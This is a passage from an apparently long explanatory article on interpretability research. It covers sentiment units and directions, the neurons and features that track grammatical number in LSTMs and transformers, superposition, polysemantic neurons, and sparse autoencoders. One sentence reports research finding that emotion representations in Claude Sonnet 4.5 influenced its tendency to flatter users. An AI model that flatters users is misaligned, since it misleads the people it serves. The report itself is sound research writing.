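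Overwriting the unit addresses that gap. The reviews changed with the unit's value in the direction its correlation with sentiment would suggest, so the unit affects what the network writes. This is the strongest of the three results, but it has limits. The unit probably never stays at an extreme throughout an ordinary review, so the experiment may exaggerate its usual influence. The team also printed samples without reporting how other units behaved when fixed in the same way. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026), by Khan, Ather and colleagues, makes the same distinction for newer models. A change in output after steering shows that a model is sensitive to a direction, but it doesn't show that the model normally relies on that direction.

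### Other units carry the same information

If almost all the information about sentiment were in one unit, a classifier without that unit should do badly. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested this with the weights OpenAI had released. They trained classifiers on all the units, on all but the sentiment unit, and on the sentiment unit alone.

| Classifier's inputs | Stanford Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Customer reviews | IMDB |
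|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 units | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
| The sentiment unit alone | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

Removing the unit lowered accuracy by at most 0.7 percentage points, and accuracy on the Stanford sentences rose slightly. Most of 1,000 classifiers, each trained on 100 randomly chosen units, beat the sentiment unit, although a random set of 100 would include it only about 2.4% of the time.

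So the small gap between 92.30% and 92.88% did not justify the conclusion that Radford and colleagues drew from it. The gap shows that the other units added little to what the sentiment unit already provided, which would also happen if they held the same information in a more scattered form. The unit is still unusual, since it took about a hundred others to match it. It was also not an accident of one training run, because Donnelly and Roegiest trained their own network and again found a strongly predictive unit. This time positive and negative were swapped, as had happened when the chip company Nvidia repeated the work.

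Their deletion experiment also has a gap, because they removed the unit from the classifier's inputs but left it in the language model. In a recurrent network every unit's new value depends on the whole previous state, so the other 4,095 units may have held information about sentiment partly because they received it from the sentiment unit at every step. To test whether the network needs the unit, one would have to ablate it while the network reads and measure how much worse the next-byte predictions become, which neither paper reports doing.

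Donnelly and Roegiest also found that the final state depends heavily on the last few words. When they added "Wonderful" to the end of every Stanford sentence, accuracy with all the units fell from 91.76% to 52.17%, close to chance. One added word hardly mattered in the much longer IMDB reviews, but ten lowered accuracy to 50.30%. Averaging each unit over the whole text made the classifier robust to these additions but lowered accuracy on short reviews by a few points. The final state therefore seems to be more a running estimate of the current passage's sentiment than a judgment of the whole review.

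### The part played by the training text

Radford and colleagues had already suspected that their network gave too much weight to the last few sentences, which they offered as one reason for its weaker results on long documents. On 598,000 Yelp reviews of businesses, accuracy levelled off after about ten labelled examples and rose little more than one percentage point as the number of examples grew ten-thousandfold. It ended at 95.22%, just below the 95.64% of a linear classifier that only counted words and short phrases. They also noted that restaurant and hotel reviews discuss hospitality, location and atmosphere, which hardly come up in product reviews.

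The network did worse on text that was less like reviews. In one test, it scored how closely two sentences were related in meaning, using descriptions of images such as "A sea turtle is hunting for fish". Its scores had a correlation of 0.79 with human ratings, compared with 0.87 for the best earlier system.

This fits the team's tentative explanation of why the unit exists. Whether a reviewer liked the product affects many of the words in the review, so a network that tracks this will predict those words better. Sentiment helps much less in predicting captions. OpenAI's announcement went further and called the phenomenon "a general property of certain large neural networks" trained to predict the next step of their input. Results from one network trained on one kind of text could not establish that the property is general.

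It is also unclear why a single unit carries so much of the signal. Radford and colleagues suggested that the LSTM's gates might be responsible. Each gate acts on a single memory cell, which could make the network more likely to store a feature in one cell than to spread it over many.

### Sentiment as a direction in transformers

The residual stream of a transformer has no such gates, and there sentiment turns up as a direction. A direction v is a list of weights, one for each number in the stream, and the activation along it is a weighted sum:

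s = v₁a₁ + v₂a₂ + … + vₙaₙ

The sentiment unit is the special case of a direction in which one weight is 1 and all the others are 0. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, looked for sentiment directions in GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. They used five methods to compute a direction from short artificial reviews ("I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it"). The simplest method subtracts the average activation on negative adjectives from the average on positive ones. The five directions were similar, and each had its weights spread over many of the stream's numbers.

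The direction responded to more than individual words. In "You never fail", the activation at "fail" was negative in GPT-2's early layers and became positive in later ones, after the network had taken "never" into account.

Tigges and colleagues also removed the direction from a model while it ran, a kind of test that was missing for the 2017 unit. They chose sentences from the Stanford Treebank that Pythia-2.8b classified correctly, and removed the activation along the direction at every token and in every layer. Accuracy fell from 100% to 62%, where guessing would give 50%. Removing random directions changed accuracy by less than 1%. Removing the sentiment direction only at commas still lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points, so the model had been collecting the sentiment of a phrase at the punctuation that followed it. Similarly, the unit in OpenAI's network had shifted at the end of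 "lost in the film".

How well a direction works depends on how researchers find it. In Pythia-1.4b, the team swapped the activation along a direction between pairs of positive and negative phrases from the Treebank. This reversed the model's answer in 53.5% of cases with a direction optimised for its effect on the output, 17.4% with one found by subtracting averages, and 0.6% with a random one. The team acknowledges that an optimised direction can overfit its training examples. They also ask whether they found one universal sentiment direction or only the largest common part of several more specific ones.

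*Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) supports the second possibility. Du, Shi and colleagues had GPT-4o describe 221 events, each with a good and a bad outcome, in four tones and for four audiences. In Llama, Mistral and Gemma models, they subtracted the activations for the bad version from those for the good one. Averaged over many events, these differences pointed in almost the same direction for every tone and audience. But in individual pairs, this shared direction accounted for only 17% to 30% of the squared length of the difference. Much of the rest presumably reflects each pair's wording, but part of it varied systematically with tone and audience. When the team added the tone component to Llama's activations, blinded judges preferred the result as a match for the intended tone in 92.8% of comparisons, and 98.7% of texts kept the requested sentiment.

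Khan and colleagues' experiments show how much an ablation result can depend on its control. In two small Qwen models, probes that used only eight directions for emotions such as joy and anger classified tweets as positive or negative with 89% and 91% accuracy. Removing those directions cut the smaller model's own accuracy from 87.2% to 77.8%, whereas removing eight random directions lowered it by 0.8 points. But the emotion directions contained about six times as much of the activations' total energy (their squared length), so removing them changed the activations much more. When the team scaled the removal down to match the random one, accuracy fell by only 3.2 points, which was still a statistically significantly larger drop than random removal caused. On film reviews the differences were smaller, and none remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

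Both Qwen models are tiny by 2026 standards, with half a billion and three billion parameters. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a far more capable commercial model. Khan and colleagues report that these representations influenced the model's behaviour, including its tendency to flatter users.

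## Neurons that track grammatical number

An English verb in the present tense must agree with its subject in number, as in "the boy greets" and "the boys greet". Number is easier to study than sentiment because it has only two values and people rarely disagree about which one is correct. Agreement also depends on sentence structure, because the verb must match its subject rather than the nearest noun, as in "the boys near the car greet" and the earlier example of the keys and the cabinet.

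### The agreement test

*Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016) turned subject-verb agreement into a test for neural networks. A language model reads a sentence up to the verb and passes if it gives the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one. A noun that stands between the subject and the verb and differs from the subject in number, such as "car" in "the keys to the car are", is called an attractor. Models can wrongly match the verb to the attractor, as people sometimes do.

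The team collected about 1.35 million test cases from Wikipedia and trained small LSTMs with 50 units. A network trained directly to predict whether the next verb would be singular or plural was wrong in 0.83% of cases, compared with 6.78% for a network trained only to predict the next word. These error rates were low partly because most of the sentences were easy. A control network that was given only the common nouns was wrong in 4.2% of cases.

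Attractors made the test much harder. In sentences with four attractors, the directly trained network had an error rate of only 17.6%, while the language model did worse than chance. A Google language model with 1.04 billion parameters, among the best of its time, chose the wrong verb in 28.5% of sentences with a single attractor. Linzen and colleagues concluded that next-word prediction alone was not enough to learn agreement.

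That conclusion soon proved wrong. By 2018 Gulordava and colleagues had trained LSTM language models on Wikipedia text, and the models did nearly as well as people on the test without any special training on agreement. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, then examined the English model to find out how.

### Two units out of 1,300

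The network has two layers of 650 units each and a vocabulary of 50,000 words. Lakretz and colleagues tested it on sentences they had built from templates, 600 for each combination of singular and plural nouns. They then repeated the tests 1,300 times, each time with a different unit set to zero. Setting unit 776 or unit 988 to zero had an unusually large effect on the results.

| Sentence type | Full network | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
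|---|---|---|---|
| The boys greet | 100% | little change | little change |
| The boys near the cars greet | 99.0% | 78.3% | little change |
| The boys near the car greet | 92.0% | 48.0% | little change |
| The boy near the car greets | 99.2% | little change | little change |
| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2% | little change | 54.2% |

"Little change" means a drop of less than 10%. Unit 776 mattered only when the subject was plural, and unit 988 only when it was singular. No other unit consistently brought the network's accuracy down to around chance on the sentences with attractors.

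The researchers removed a unit while the network was reading and measured the effect on the network's own predictions, so the result does not depend on a separate classifier. Radford and colleagues had not reported such a test for the sentiment unit. Without the template sentences, the researchers would probably have missed the singular unit, 988. On Linzen's Wikipedia sentences, removing it had no effect comparable to that of removing unit 776, which lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%.

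### How the gates hold on to the subject

In the notation of Lakretz and colleagues, the LSTM's rule for updating a memory cell and the unit's output are:

Cₜ = fₜ Cₜ₋₁ + iₜ C̃ₜ

hₜ = oₜ tanh(Cₜ)

Here f is the keep gate, i is the write gate and C̃ is the candidate value. A third gate, o, controls how much of the cell's content reaches the rest of the network. To carry the number of "boys" past "car", the plural unit would ideally behave like this:

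| Word just read | Keep gate f | Write gate i | Candidate C̃ | Cell value C | Output gate o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| boys | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| near | 1 | 0 | any | −1 | 0 |
| the | 1 | 0 | any | −1 | 0 |
| car | 1 | 0 | any | −1 | 1 |

At "boys", the keep gate clears the old content and the write gate lets the new value in. The write gate then shuts, so the candidate value from "car" is multiplied by zero and never enters the cell. After "car", when a verb is due, the output gate opens and the unit outputs tanh(−1), or about −0.76.

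The unit stores a plural as a negative number, so its weights to plural verbs must also be negative. Suppose they are −2 for "greet" and +2 for "greets". The unit then adds 1.52 to the logit of "greet" and subtracts 1.52 from the logit of "greets", which by itself makes "greet" about 21 times as probable as "greets". If the unit is set to zero, both contributions disappear and the verb depends only on the rest of the network.

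The measured gates followed this pattern closely in both units. In the singular unit, the write gate opens for "boy" and stays shut for "boys". The write gate deviated from the ideal only by staying slightly open for one word after the subject. Lakretz and colleagues speculate that this helps with compound nouns such as "boy scouts", where the second noun determines the number.

### What controls the gates

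Something has to open and shut these gates at the right words, so the team looked for units that followed the sentence's grammatical structure. They measured this structure by the number of phrases still incomplete at each word. In "Ten really ecstatic cousins of four teachers are quickly laughing", the number is 1 at "Ten", rises to 6 at "teachers" and falls to 2 at "are". The team chose test sentences in which the number did not simply grow with the word's position. A linear regression on all the units' activations accounted for 85% of the variation in this number.

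A few units had unusually large weights in this regression. Ablating them together hurt agreement across an attractor more than ablating random groups of the same size, although the difference was not quite statistically significant in one of the five conditions (p = 0.052).

One of these units, number 1150, is easy to interpret. Its activation rises at the subject, stays high until the subject's verb and drops immediately afterwards, even when a relative clause with its own verb comes in between. Its weights to the gates of the two number units are between 7 and 16 standard deviations from the average incoming weight, positive for the keep gates and negative for the write gates. While unit 1150 is active, it pushes the keep gates towards 1 and the write gates towards 0, as in the rows for "near", "the" and "car" in the table. When its activation turns negative after the verb, the push reverses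 and the number units can store a new subject's number.

This account of unit 1150 is based on its weights and the timing of its activity. When the team ablated each of the 1,300 units in turn, removing unit 1150 did not consistently reduce accuracy to around chance, whereas removing unit 776 or 988 did. They also did not report whether removing unit 1150 affected the number units' gates. The evidence that it controls those gates is therefore weaker than the evidence that units 776 and 988 affect the verb.

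### Other units follow the latest noun

Removing either number unit did not hurt performance on "the boys greet", so other units must also carry number. To find out how, Lakretz and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the subject's number from activations in the rest of the network when the network processed the subject. They then applied the same classifier at later words. It worked for several words, but from the second noun on it was consistently wrong, because the activations now reflected the number of "car".

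The team identified ten of these short-range units. Ablating them worsened agreement even in the simple sentences. The two long-range units almost always held the correct number, even in sentences where the network chose the wrong verb. Some of its mistakes may therefore come from short-range units outweighing the long-range ones. The network had learned both to track the subject and to follow the nearest noun, and it used both methods at once.

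### Grammar or rules of thumb?

Because unit 1150 is linked to the number units, Lakretz and colleagues inferred that superficial heuristics cannot fully explain agreement in such a network. They think the network has learned, to some extent, to build and use representations of sentence structure.

Kuncoro and colleagues suggested a simpler explanation in 2018, that an LSTM might carry forward the number of the first noun in the sentence. This rule would succeed on every template in the ablation study, since the subject is always the first noun. The accuracy figures therefore can't rule it out, and the argument that the LSTM uses sentence structure depends on how unit 1150 behaves.

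In *Distinct patterns of syntactic agreement errors in recurrent networks and humans* (2018), Linzen and Leonard found evidence of another heuristic, that relative clauses are short. They gave their networks sentence beginnings such as "The lion that the tigers" and "The lion that the extremely hungry tigers". The next verb must be plural in both, because its subject is "tigers". The longer the relative clause already was, the more often the networks chose a singular verb to match "lion", as if the clause were over, even though the last word of the input was "tigers".

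Linzen and Leonard also compared the networks with people. The attractor, "singers", is inside a relative clause in "The demo tape that promoted the rock singers" and inside a prepositional phrase in "The demo tape from the popular rock singers". People made slightly fewer errors after the relative clause, but the networks made many more. Additional attractors increased the networks' errors without affecting people's. These networks were trained specifically to predict verb number, so the results may not apply to a language model.

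### Where the mechanism breaks down

Better evidence came from a follow-up on Italian language models, *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020). Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues studied the Italian model that Gulordava's team had released and trained 19 more that differed only in their random seeds. Number units appeared in nearly all 20 models, with the same gate pattern in 19. In seven models, a single unit handled both singular and plural, storing one as a positive value and the other as a negative value. Long-distance gender agreement, as between an Italian noun and its adjective, relied on similarly few units.

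Ablating the two most important number units in each network reduced average accuracy to about chance on sentences with a plural subject and a singular attractor. Ablating more units reduced it to around 10%, so the networks chose the singular in most of these sentences. They seemed to default to the singular without the number units.

If a network has so few number units, it should be unable to hold two numbers over a distance at once. The researchers tested this prediction with two kinds of sentence, given here in English:

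- **One after the other:** "The sons say that the friend next to the boys knows ..."
- **Nested:** "The sons that the girl next to the fathers loves avoid ..."

In the first sentence, the network can discard the number of "sons" at the verb "say", before it has to store the number of "friend". The main number unit in the released network returned to around zero after the first verb, then stored the second subject's number. The network made almost no errors on the second verb, where a rule that always used the first noun would have failed.

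In the nested sentence, the number unit stored the number of "sons" until "avoid", so the network usually chose the correct form of the outer verb. But the unit could not also store the number of "girl". When the two subjects differed in number, the network performed worse than chance on the inner verb, "loves", because it applied the number of "sons". Without the phrase "next to the fathers", it still made many errors on this verb but did better than chance, presumably because the short-range units could track the number of an adjacent subject.

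Lakretz and colleagues then showed such sentences to 61 native Italian speakers, one word at a time, and asked them to report any mistakes. Like the network, the participants missed more errors on the inner verb than on the outer one, even though the outer verb is further from its subject. But in the long nested sentences, they stayed slightly above chance on the inner verb (p = 0.028), while the network fell below chance. Lengthening the inner clause had no statistically significant effect on the participants' performance.

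The team concludes that the network lacks genuine recursion, in which the same procedure would work at every level of nesting. They suggest that people may have a similar but higher limit, since sentences with three such levels are almost impossible to understand. The network's mechanism is more sophisticated than a first-noun rule because it resets for a new clause and carries a number past an inner verb, but it only works for one long-distance subject at a time.

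### A transformer neuron that promotes "an"

A transformer can remember "boys" without a memory cell because attention heads at later words can still access the residual stream at that position. Individual neurons can still have a large effect on grammatical choices. Miller and Neo (2023), in *We found an neuron in GPT-2*, studied how the second-largest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, chooses between "a" and "an". Like number agreement, this choice requires one word to fit another, but it is puzzling because the right article depends on a word the model has not produced yet.

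"We Found An Neuron in GPT-2" uses a prompt about climbing an apple tree and picking fruit, after which the model gave " an" a probability of 64%. With "lemon" in place of "apple", the model preferred " a". Patching activations from the apple run into the lemon run, one neuron at a time, showed that neuron 892 in layer 31 alone restored 50% of the logit difference between the two articles. Patching the whole layer restored 49%, so its other neurons contributed nothing overall.

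The neuron's output weights closely match the model's stored vector for " an". When active, the neuron adds a similar vector to the residual stream, which raises the logit of " an". On a sample of 10 million tokens from varied texts, the model also predicted " an" more often when the neuron was more active. The relationship was noisy, and other neurons have similar output weights.

Miller and Neo found no single earlier layer that was mainly responsible for activating the neuron, and they did not claim to fully explain how the model chooses the article. They explained how the neuron affects the output, but not how the network predicts that a word beginning with a vowel will follow. The 2019 study had at least proposed an answer to the equivalent question for the number units.

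### Number that is encoded and number that is used

In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022), Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues looked for number in BERT, a 2018 Google transformer that predicts hidden words from the text on both sides. They wanted to separate encodings that a probe can read from encodings that the model uses. They found a number direction with a linear probe, removed it from the activations, and checked whether BERT still chose the right verb form.

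If r is the list of activations at a word and θ is the probe's direction, removing that direction gives:

r′ = r − (θ · r / θ · θ) θ

The new activations are zero along θ, so this probe can no longer extract anything from them. Another probe might detect number along a different direction, so the team trained a new probe on r′ and repeated the procedure until no linear probe could detect number.

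Probes could read number almost perfectly from nouns and from visible verbs in every layer, but BERT encoded it along different directions for nouns and verbs. Removing the noun directions from the subject noun, or the verb directions from the hidden verb's position, caused errors in BERT's choice of verb. Removing the verb directions from the subject noun had no effect, and removing the noun directions from the hidden verb's position had little.

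A probe trained on nouns and verbs together also scored almost perfectly, but removing its directions at the verb's position had little effect on BERT's choice of verb form. This ablation showed that BERT relied on something else at the verb, although the probe's accuracy alone would have suggested that BERT has one code for number in both nouns and verbs.

Lasri and colleagues also traced roughly where number information passes from noun to verb. Removing it from the noun hurt BERT's performance only in the first eight of its twelve layers, while removing it at the verb's position hurt performance only from about the ninth layer on. To find the route the information took, they blocked attention between positions. Accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points when they prevented the verb's position from attending to the noun, and by up to 40 when they prevented every word from doing so. Most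 of the information therefore reached the verb through the words in between.

### Plural as the marked number

Solinsky and Pakhomov hypothesized that attention copies a singular marker from "man" to the position where the verb is due. They tested this with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's activations as short lists of learned features. In three of their four sets of sentences, they found no singular markers on nouns in Pythia-70m. The features that affected the verb were active on plural nouns, and some were specific to certain meanings. One responded mainly to words for people, such as "women" and "farmers", and another to words for objects, such as "lamps" and "trucks".

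They measured each feature's effect with pairs of sentences that differed only in the subject's number. To remove a plural feature, they gave it the value it had in the singular sentence, and to add one they did the reverse. They then calculated how far the model's preferences across 367 pairs of verb forms moved towards those for the other sentence. A score of 0 means no movement and 1 means the whole distance. These are the scores for the strongest feature in each model's token embeddings:

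| Model | Phrase after the subject: removed | Phrase after the subject: added | Verb in an inner clause: removed | Verb in an inner clause: added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.19 |
| Gemma-2-2b | 0.47 | 0.25 | 1.10 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

Solinsky and Pakhomov conclude that these models mark the plural and treat the singular as the default, much as English adds an "s" to most plural nouns and nothing to singular ones. In Pythia-70m, a feature near the output favours singular verbs unless a plural subject suppresses it. Solinsky and Pakhomov think the asymmetry comes from the language the models learned from, not from a peculiarity of neural networks.

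The evidence that the models treat the singular as the default is good but incomplete. Nearly all the number features found in the larger models were plural, but Llama also had a singular feature that affected verbs inside relative clauses. In Llama, adding a plural feature had more effect than removing it, while the other two models showed the opposite. For Gemma and Llama, the search covered only the embeddings, so later layers could represent the singular differently.

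The features must also overlap or interact. In Pythia, the removal scores of the eight plural features for sentences with a phrase after the subject add up to about 3.5, although the whole distance is 1. The authors suspect that their autoencoders split some features that belong together.

### What carried over from the LSTM

The main finding of 2019 held up in transformers. Training on text alone can produce internal representations of number that affect the choice of a distant verb, and researchers can change the verb by changing those representations. The singular default in Pythia also matches the behaviour of the damaged Italian networks. It is harder to reconcile with the English LSTM, which had a separate unit for singular subjects. However, Lakretz and colleagues note that Jumelet and colleagues found a singular default in that network using another method.

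Pythia also has trouble with inner clauses because, as in the LSTM, the number of the main subject interferes with that of the inner subject. When the main subject is plural, one feature spreads to every later word of the inner clause, whereas the LSTM keeps the number in one cell. The feature helps with the main verb, but in "The boys that the mother ..." it pushes the model towards a plural inner verb. When Solinsky and Pakhomov removed the feature from the last word, the model's preference for the correct singular verb increased.

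Unlike the LSTM, the transformers in these studies did not rely on one or two units to track number. In BERT and Pythia, researchers found number encoded in directions and features that combine many of each network's values. Lakretz and colleagues suspect that the LSTM's gates favour storing information in single units, as Radford and colleagues had suggested for sentiment.

No one in these studies has found a transformer counterpart to unit 1150. An attention head that copies number to the verb has to attend to the subject and ignore other nouns, so Solinsky and Pakhomov searched an important head in Pythia for a feature that marks the subject. They ablated each of 1,024 candidate features in the head's queries, and 11.0% of the ablations weakened the transfer of number by more than half, compared with 11.6% for random directions. They had located much of the number information and the head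 that moves it, but not what directs that head to the subject.

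## Why most neurons do not stand for one thing

A randomly chosen transformer neuron is unlikely to resemble the LSTM's plural unit, because most neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features. Solinsky and Pakhomov cite examples from ResNet50, an image classifier, in which one neuron responds to lipstick and wild boars, and another to clock faces, combination locks and tall ground-walking birds.

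*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar neuron in Pythia-70m. It responds to "factors" after "prime", to "Coven" after "International" and to many other unrelated combinations. Across 10 billion tokens, 16 of the 20 examples that activated it most strongly were German words beginning with "Schönhe", such as "Schönheit" (beauty).

### Three features in two numbers

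One likely cause is that a language model has far more useful features to represent than it has neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that a network can store more features than it has dimensions, by giving each feature a direction and letting the directions overlap. They call this superposition. Their toy network compresses a list of features x into a shorter list h and then tries to recover x:

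h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction of one feature, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. For three equally important and equally rare features in two dimensions, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle, with the directions 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The network reads a feature from h by taking the dot product with that feature's direction. The cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5, so each feature that is present adds −0.5 to the readings for the other two. This is the interference. If a feature is either absent (0) or present (1), and b is zero, the readings are:

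| Features present | Stored numbers h | Readings for A, B, C | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is present, ReLU removes the interference completely. Two features together come out at half strength, and all three cancel out.

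How much this matters depends on how often features occur together. Suppose each feature is present 1% of the time, independently of the others. Then only about 1% of the inputs that contain a feature contain more than one, and superposition gives an average squared error of 0.00015. A network that gave A and B one number each and ignored C would have an error of 0.01, about 66 times as large. If each feature were present half the time, superposition would have an error of 0.56, slightly worse than the 0.50 from ignoring C.

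The example also shows why individual neurons can be hard to interpret. If the two stored numbers are neurons, the first is positive for A and negative for both B and C. The second is positive for B and negative for C. Neither neuron stands for one feature, although each feature has its own direction.

Elhage and colleagues found the same trade-off when they trained networks to store five features of varying importance in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon interfere positively. ReLU alone does not remove this interference, but a slightly negative bias b can cancel small amounts of it.

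Larger networks have much more room for features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. But Elhage and colleagues warn that it is very unclear how far their results from toy models apply to real networks.

Gurnee and colleagues found some evidence of superposition in Pythia. Three neurons in the same layer respond to "social security", but each also responds to many other things, sometimes more strongly. The sum of their activations nearly always separates "social security" from every other combination of tokens the team observed, because the three neurons respond to little else in common. Word pairs suit superposition well, since only one pair can end at any given token.

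A shortage of neurons may not be the only cause. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works*, a 2024 survey, describes a mathematical result by Lecomte and colleagues that random starting weights can produce polysemantic neurons even in a network with more neurons than features.

### How common are clean neurons?

Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that do stand for one thing using sparse probes, which are linear classifiers restricted to at most k neurons. When k is 1, the probe finds the single neuron that best predicts a feature. They tested more than 100 features in seven Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The early layers seemed to rely heavily on superposition. Some neurons in the middle layers appeared to be dedicated to one kind of text, such as French, US patents or code in the programming language Go. One of them responds to the word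 "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages. The team started from features and searched for matching neurons, so these results do not show what share of all neurons stand for one thing.

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, reasoned that a neuron that reappears in separately trained models is more likely to have one clear meaning. They compared five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random seeds. They matched each neuron in one model with the neuron in each of the others whose activations correlated most strongly with its own over 100 million tokens. They then subtracted the correlation that random mixtures of neurons would produce, and counted a neuron as universal if the average remaining correlation was above 0.5.

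In the medium-sized GPT-2, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.3%) counted as universal. The share was about the same in Pythia-160m but 4.2% in the small GPT-2. Most of these neurons were easy to interpret. One responded when the previous token contained a comma, and another to medical text. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that more than 80% of such neurons remained universal through later training, and that ablating them significantly increased the loss.

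The figures of 1% to 4% are only a rough guide to how many neurons are clean. The researchers acknowledge that the 0.5 threshold has no principled basis. A clean neuron that appears in only one training run would not pass. But Elhage and colleagues found that correlations between features influence which ones share a neuron, so a polysemantic neuron might reappear with the same mixture and pass.

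In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) tried to interpret all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of each neuron, then used it to predict the neuron's activations. Each explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. OpenAI reported that over 1,000 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority of explanations scored poorly. A low score does not prove that a neuron is polysemantic, because GPT-4's explanations were worse than those written by people, and a neuron could represent a single concept that people have no word for.

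### Neurons that look clean on their strongest examples

High scores can mislead too, because researchers often judge a neuron by the texts that activate it most. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) examined the sentences that most strongly activated unit 221 in BERT's last layer. The sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia described events and began with a date, such as "On 15 September 1940". Those from novels described people taking things out of pockets and cases. A researcher who used only one of these collections would have been confident in an incomplete explanation of the unit.

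Bolukbasi and colleagues examined 25 randomly chosen neurons in BERT and found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four collections of sentences. Two annotators agreed that the ten sentences that activated a neuron most strongly shared a pattern for 80% of the neurons. They agreed about as often for randomly chosen directions in the activation space (82%), but for only 14% of random groups of sentences. A pattern in the strongest examples is therefore weak evidence that a neuron differs from a random direction. Their main explanation is that BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences at the far end of almost any direction tend to resemble each other. Each collection also occupies its own region of the activation space, which is why the pattern changes from one collection to the next.

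*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) checked 300 of the GPT-2 XL neurons whose explanations had scored at least 0.8. By the paper's count, about 0.6% of the model's neurons had scored that high. On average, only 64% of the sentences that fitted an explanation activated its neuron, and 50% of the sentences that activated a neuron fitted its explanation. One neuron that supposedly represented days of the week responded to "Wednesday" but not to "Thursday" in the test sentences.

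Huang and colleagues show how a wrong explanation of a neuron can get a high score. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", and GPT-4 explains it as "the years 2000 and 2001". The scoring used ten texts, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. The first five would contain no counterexample, and a random text is very unlikely to mention 2001. The explanation could therefore score perfectly despite being wrong about 2001.

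They also used patching to test whether the neurons affected the model's output as the explanations implied. For example, given "The year after 2023 is", the model should answer "2001" if the activation that represents the year comes from a run with "2000" in the prompt. On most tasks, patching the neurons that GPT-4's explanations picked out worked about as well as patching random neurons. Neurons chosen for their correlation with the concept did much better, but it still took hundreds of them. The team found no task on which patching one neuron was enough. In a smaller GPT-2, however, the "an" neuron alone accounted for half the difference between two articles.

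### Finding directions with sparse autoencoders

If features are overlapping directions, researchers need a way to find them without knowing in advance what the features are. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns such directions from a language model's activations. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used a version that works as follows:

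1. **Encode.** Multiply the list of activations x by a learned matrix to get a score for each of a very large number of candidate features.
2. **Select.** Keep the k largest scores and set the others to zero.
3. **Decode.** Multiply each remaining score by that candidate's learned direction and add up the results.
4. **Correct.** Compare this reconstruction with x and adjust the autoencoder's weights to reduce the squared error.

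In symbols, with b as a learned offset:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

error = ‖x − x̂‖²

Suppose an autoencoder has learned the three directions of the triangle, with k = 1 and b = 0. Given the activations (−0.5, 0.87), it calculates scores of −0.5, 1 and −0.5. It keeps only the score of 1, for B, and multiplies it by B's direction, which gives back (−0.5, 0.87) with no error. The autoencoder therefore represents the activations as a short list ("B, at strength 1") instead of two numbers that each mix several features.

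Solinsky and Pakhomov point out that without selection, an autoencoder could copy each activation into its own slot and learn nothing. Researchers at Anthropic have used an L1 penalty on the scores to prevent this.

Gao and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16 million candidate features on GPT-4. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. These had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active at any token on average. One feature responded most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and more weakly to similar bridges and nearby attractions. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. Other features responded to brain science or to security flaws in computer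 code, and many responded to the same concept in several languages.

These autoencoders still missed a good deal. Templeton and colleagues report that theirs left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained. In their largest autoencoder, 65% of the features were "dead", meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with their autoencoder's reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its computation.

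### Do autoencoders find the model's own features?

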